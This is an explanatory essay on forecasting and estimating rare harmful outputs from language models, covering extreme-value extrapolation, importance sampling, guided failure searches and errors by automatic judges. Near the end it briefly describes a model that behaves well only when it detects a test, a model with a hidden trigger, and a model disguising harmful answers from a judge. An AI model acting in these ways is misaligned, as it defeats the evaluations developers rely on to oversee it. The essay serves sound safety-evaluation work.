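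A language model picks each word partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows a specified behaviour. Suppose one query gets a dangerous answer once in 2,000 tries and another never does. A test that samples one answer to each will almost certainly find no dangerous answer, but if users send the first query thousands of times, some will get one.

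Researchers can measure this probability by sampling many answers to the same query. For one exact sentence, they can instead multiply the probabilities the model gives each successive word. This takes a single pass through the model and works even for sentences too unlikely to appear in a sample, but it doesn't count other ways of saying the same thing.

The most dangerous query in a large collection is usually worse than the most dangerous one in a small collection. Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse. They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

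score = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p* and has no upper or lower limit, so any forecast of the score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers then plot each of the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory suggests these points should lie close to a straight line if the tail has the Gumbel shape. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in 10,000, or one in 100,000, would exceed.

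The table shows a simplified example with a line through two points. The first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | −ln *p* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | 4.1 | −1.41 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.41 to the score. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures, yet the forecast is that one query in 100,000 will fail about once in 60 tries. This forecast is sensitive to the few measurements it is based on. If the second measurement had been a third as large, at 1 in 30,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about a fifth as large, at about 1 in 310. The Gumbel shape is an assumption, as it was for the rain at Maiquetía, though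 here it applies to the transformed score.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four models from the AI company Anthropic, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their forecasts with those from a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its forecast for extreme ones.

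They also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability would exceed a chosen threshold, and the chance that a whole deployment would produce at least one harmful answer. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
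| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these large errors were probably for extremely unlikely sentences, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

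The straight-line method underestimated the highest probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they falsely reassure developers. The straight-line method's average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000, while the log-normal method hardly improved.

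Most of these tests used the probability that a model would produce one exact sentence. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from another Anthropic model and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. They correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half its tries 75 per cent of the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but a model's answers may not match what it does in practice.

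The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. If a model answers 100,000 queries once each, and each query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. Developers who look only for queries that fail regularly would overlook this risk.

The deployments in these tests were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test sets. One day's two billion messages is more than six orders of magnitude larger than a test set of 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but they could not test this at that scale.

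### Sampling from a more failure-prone version

If a failure is too rare to sample, researchers can sample from a version of the model that fails more often and then correct for the difference. This is importance sampling, which developers also use to make rare events common in training. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives answer *x* to a query, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the failure-prone version does. Researchers draw *k* answers from the failure-prone version, and a judge sets *h*(*x*) to 1 for each harmful answer and 0 for the rest. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is

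(1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all *k* answers

Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 times and the failure-prone version does so 20 per cent of the time. If every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the failure-prone version, researchers weight each one by 1/2,000. They can expect 100 harmful answers in 500 from the failure-prone version, so the estimated rate for the original model is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a relative error of about 9 per cent. Sampling the original model directly would take about 1.25 million answers to reach the same precision.

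The failure-prone version must also produce the same kinds of failure as the original. Otherwise, nearly every estimate can be too low, even though the method is right on average. Suppose that 80 per cent of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the failure-prone version gives only once in 100,000 answers, and the rest are of a kind that it gives 20 per cent of the time. In 99.5 per cent of runs of 500 answers, researchers will see only the second kind and estimate a rate of about 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the true figure. In the other runs, a single answer of the first kind has a weight of 8 and raises the estimate to about 1.6 per cent, which is 160 times too high.

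Researchers often check an estimate by looking at how much the weights vary. In the usual run of this example, all the harmful answers have the same weight, so the check shows no problem. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this can happen even when the sample has missed important kinds of failure.

### Estimates for harmful answers

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to five openly available models and 313 harmful requests from a standard safety test. They first used plain sampling to show how much testing a single answer can miss. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B,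 the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. These figures count requests that got at least one harmful answer, so they do not show how often each request got one.

Importance sampling gave similar estimates to plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This reduction is much smaller than in the example above, where every harmful answer had the same weight. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. But their reference figures came from 10,000 plain samples per request, in which only one failure would be expected at that rate. Such a figure has a relative error of about 100 per cent, so it cannot closely confirm the estimate. Some of their estimates were as low as 1 in 200 billion, far too low for them to check by plain sampling.

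In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) retested the method with 1,024 samples on three categories of harm. Its average estimates were wrong by 31, 44 and 129 per cent, compared with 14, 16 and 26 per cent for their own method. This ranking is tentative because they were evaluating a method they had developed and ran each method only five times. The failures were also fairly common, with probabilities between 0.25 and 3.8 per cent. At the first category's rate of 2.6 per cent, 1,024 ordinary answers would contain about 27 failures.

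Their method samples every word from the original model. It writes many answers at once, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful. It then copies answers in promising groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, ten copies of an answer with a weight of 1/100 would each get a weight of 1/1,000. On a failure with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the most efficient version needed roughly half as many samples as plain sampling. Its average estimate was off by 4.2 per cent, compared with 10.5 and 34.7 per cent for two methods that first prepare a failure-prone sampler and then draw the same number of samples. It also took less time in the tests on harmful requests because it skips that preparation.

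### Tests with known probabilities

To test these methods on much rarer events, researchers need events whose probability they can find independently. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a small model produces a particular next word or word fragment after a random input. The model always gave its most likely output, so all the randomness came from the input, whereas Angell and colleagues fixed the query and studied how the answers varied.

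Wu and Hilton ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the reference probabilities, which lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,500 runs. Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by methods that extrapolated from the model's internal calculations. Both beat plain sampling, which would almost always have found no examples of the rare output.

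Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one particular word could block it. Yang and colleagues moved closer to real failures by estimating the chance that a chosen word would appear anywhere in a passage of up to 50 words or word fragments. Plain sampling would require about 100 billion passages to estimate a probability of 1 in a billion to within 10 per cent. Yang and colleagues instead added up the probability that the model gave the word at each step of a passage until the word first appeared, so even passages without the word contributed to the estimate.

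For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, importance sampling with a failure-prone model needed on average over 800 times less computing than plain sampling, including the computing used to prepare that model. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 128 samples typically gave estimates with a 95th-percentile error of about 1.2 orders of magnitude, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

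The efficiency gain was much smaller when the event required three words. It was up to 35-fold if the words had to appear in a set order and up to 11-fold if they could appear in any order, which gives the model more ways to produce the event. For the more common combinations, plain sampling was more efficient. A harmful answer can take far more forms than three words in any order, and researchers have no step-by-step probability to check the estimate against. Yang and colleagues say that realistic failures still lack reference probabilities precise enough for such a test.

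### Searching for failures

Developers can also look for situations in which a system fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this with programs trained by reinforcement learning to drive a simulated car or keep a simulated human body standing. With a typical finished program, the body fell only once in 110,000 runs, too seldom for the researchers to learn which starting positions were dangerous. Falls had been much more common with earlier versions during training, so the researchers used those falls to train a network to predict which starting positions would lead to a fall. They then tested the finished program on the positions the network rated most dangerous.

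The table compares this guided testing with random testing. "Estimating the rate" means getting within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time.

| Task | Runs to find one failure, random | Runs to find one failure, guided | Runs to estimate the rate, random | Runs to estimate the rate, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

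On the standing task, guided testing found a failure about 3,000 times faster than random testing but estimated the failure rate only 34 times faster. One dangerous starting position is enough to show that the program can fail. Estimating how often it fails required sampling all the important kinds of failure and reweighting them by how often each starting position would occur.

The approach assumes that weaker versions of a program and the final version fail in similar ways. Replaying the exact situations that had caused failures in training was less reliable. One of the five standing programs had learned to handle all of those situations but still fell in others.

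Yang and colleagues describe searches of this kind in which one language model repeatedly revises a prompt until another misbehaves. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheaper and a more capable model to write the prompts for such a search. They chose the better model 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent if they had always chosen the model that was more often better. Their accuracy was 79 per cent when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference to the result.

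A prompt that makes a model fail half the time could cause a million failures a day if users send it often, or none if nobody sends it. Wu and Hilton note that a search for such prompts can serve as a form of importance sampling if researchers can calculate how likely each input is to appear, both in the search and in normal use. They could calculate this because they generated their inputs from a formula, but developers have no such formula for what the public will type.

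### Different users, faulty judges and missing definitions

Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source, and did not study what happens when the sources differ. Even small changes in wording may affect the risk of failure. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of giving a harmful answer. For one paraphrase of that request, the estimate was 19 per cent, about 200,000 times higher. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will rarely give harmful answers on the same topic.

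Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of the paraphrases to forecast the worst result among the rest, with good accuracy. But they split the paraphrases at random, so both groups would have contained wordings of the same requests. The test does not show how well the forecast would work for new topics, or for attackers who change their prompts after seeing what fails.

Automatic judges can also make failures seem more common than they are. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, then 63 per cent of requests will seem to get at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, even if the model never fails. That could account for most of the 74 per cent reported for Llama-3.1-8B. But the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9 per cent of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its false-alarm rate for that model was probably no higher than about 1 in 50,000. If the rate was similar for Llama,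 most of the requests flagged for that model did get a harmful answer.

Better sampling cannot correct errors by the judge that decides which answers are harmful. When a failure is rare, a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as also happens with the automatic detectors that developers use after release. The judge may also miss harmful answers, including those that a capable model has disguised.

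An estimate also covers only the failures included in its definition. In a test with a small story-writing model, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold at which a story counted as toxic, which made toxic stories 6.6 times as common. When they reused samples drawn for the stricter definition, two methods that depend on a failure-prone sampler underestimated the new rate by about 60 per cent. Most versions of their own method were within about 2 per cent of the new rate because their samples came from the original model. Developers who keep such samples can reuse them to estimate the rate of a new kind of harm once they recognise it.

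The hardest case for all these methods is a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Its elicitation probabilities would be low for every test query, so extrapolating from the highest ones would underestimate the risk. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did in Deployment Simulation, makes a test harder to recognise. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of a catastrophic act over a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a small probability to anything the model might meet in deployment. They add that catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that a model could not meet the definition by accident. Their experiments were far simpler, so the idea remains untested.

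### Failures that must not happen even once

Suppose a service will handle a trillion messages before its next major update, and one kind of failure would be a disaster if it happened even once. If the probability of that failure is 1 in a trillion per message, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, developers would need to lower the probability per message to about 1 in 100 trillion.

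Extrapolation can forecast the quantity that matters, which is the chance of one or more failures in a whole deployment. But going from 1,000 test queries to a trillion messages means extrapolating across nine orders of magnitude. Even within the range that Jones and colleagues tested, this forecast was off by an average factor of about 20. If a forecast of 1 per cent were too low by that factor, the true chance would be about 20 per cent.

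Importance sampling can estimate very small probabilities for a given prompt, but a disaster may come from a prompt that only one person sends. An estimate for the whole service would have to include that prompt and weight it correctly. The method also needs a failure-prone version of the model that produces the disaster in the same ways the original would, and nobody has an example of the disaster to compare with that version's output.

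Search is more useful here than for estimating rates, because if a single failure is unacceptable, developers have reason to fix any route to it they find, however rarely users would take it. But a search that finds nothing does not put an upper limit on the risk. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, yet the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A model with a hidden trigger could be just as hard to search, and its probability of failure might be harder to calculate.

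Developers would learn little from deployment about whether their forecast was right. If they put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and no disaster happens, that outcome is only about 5 per cent more likely under their estimate than if the true chance were 1 in 20.
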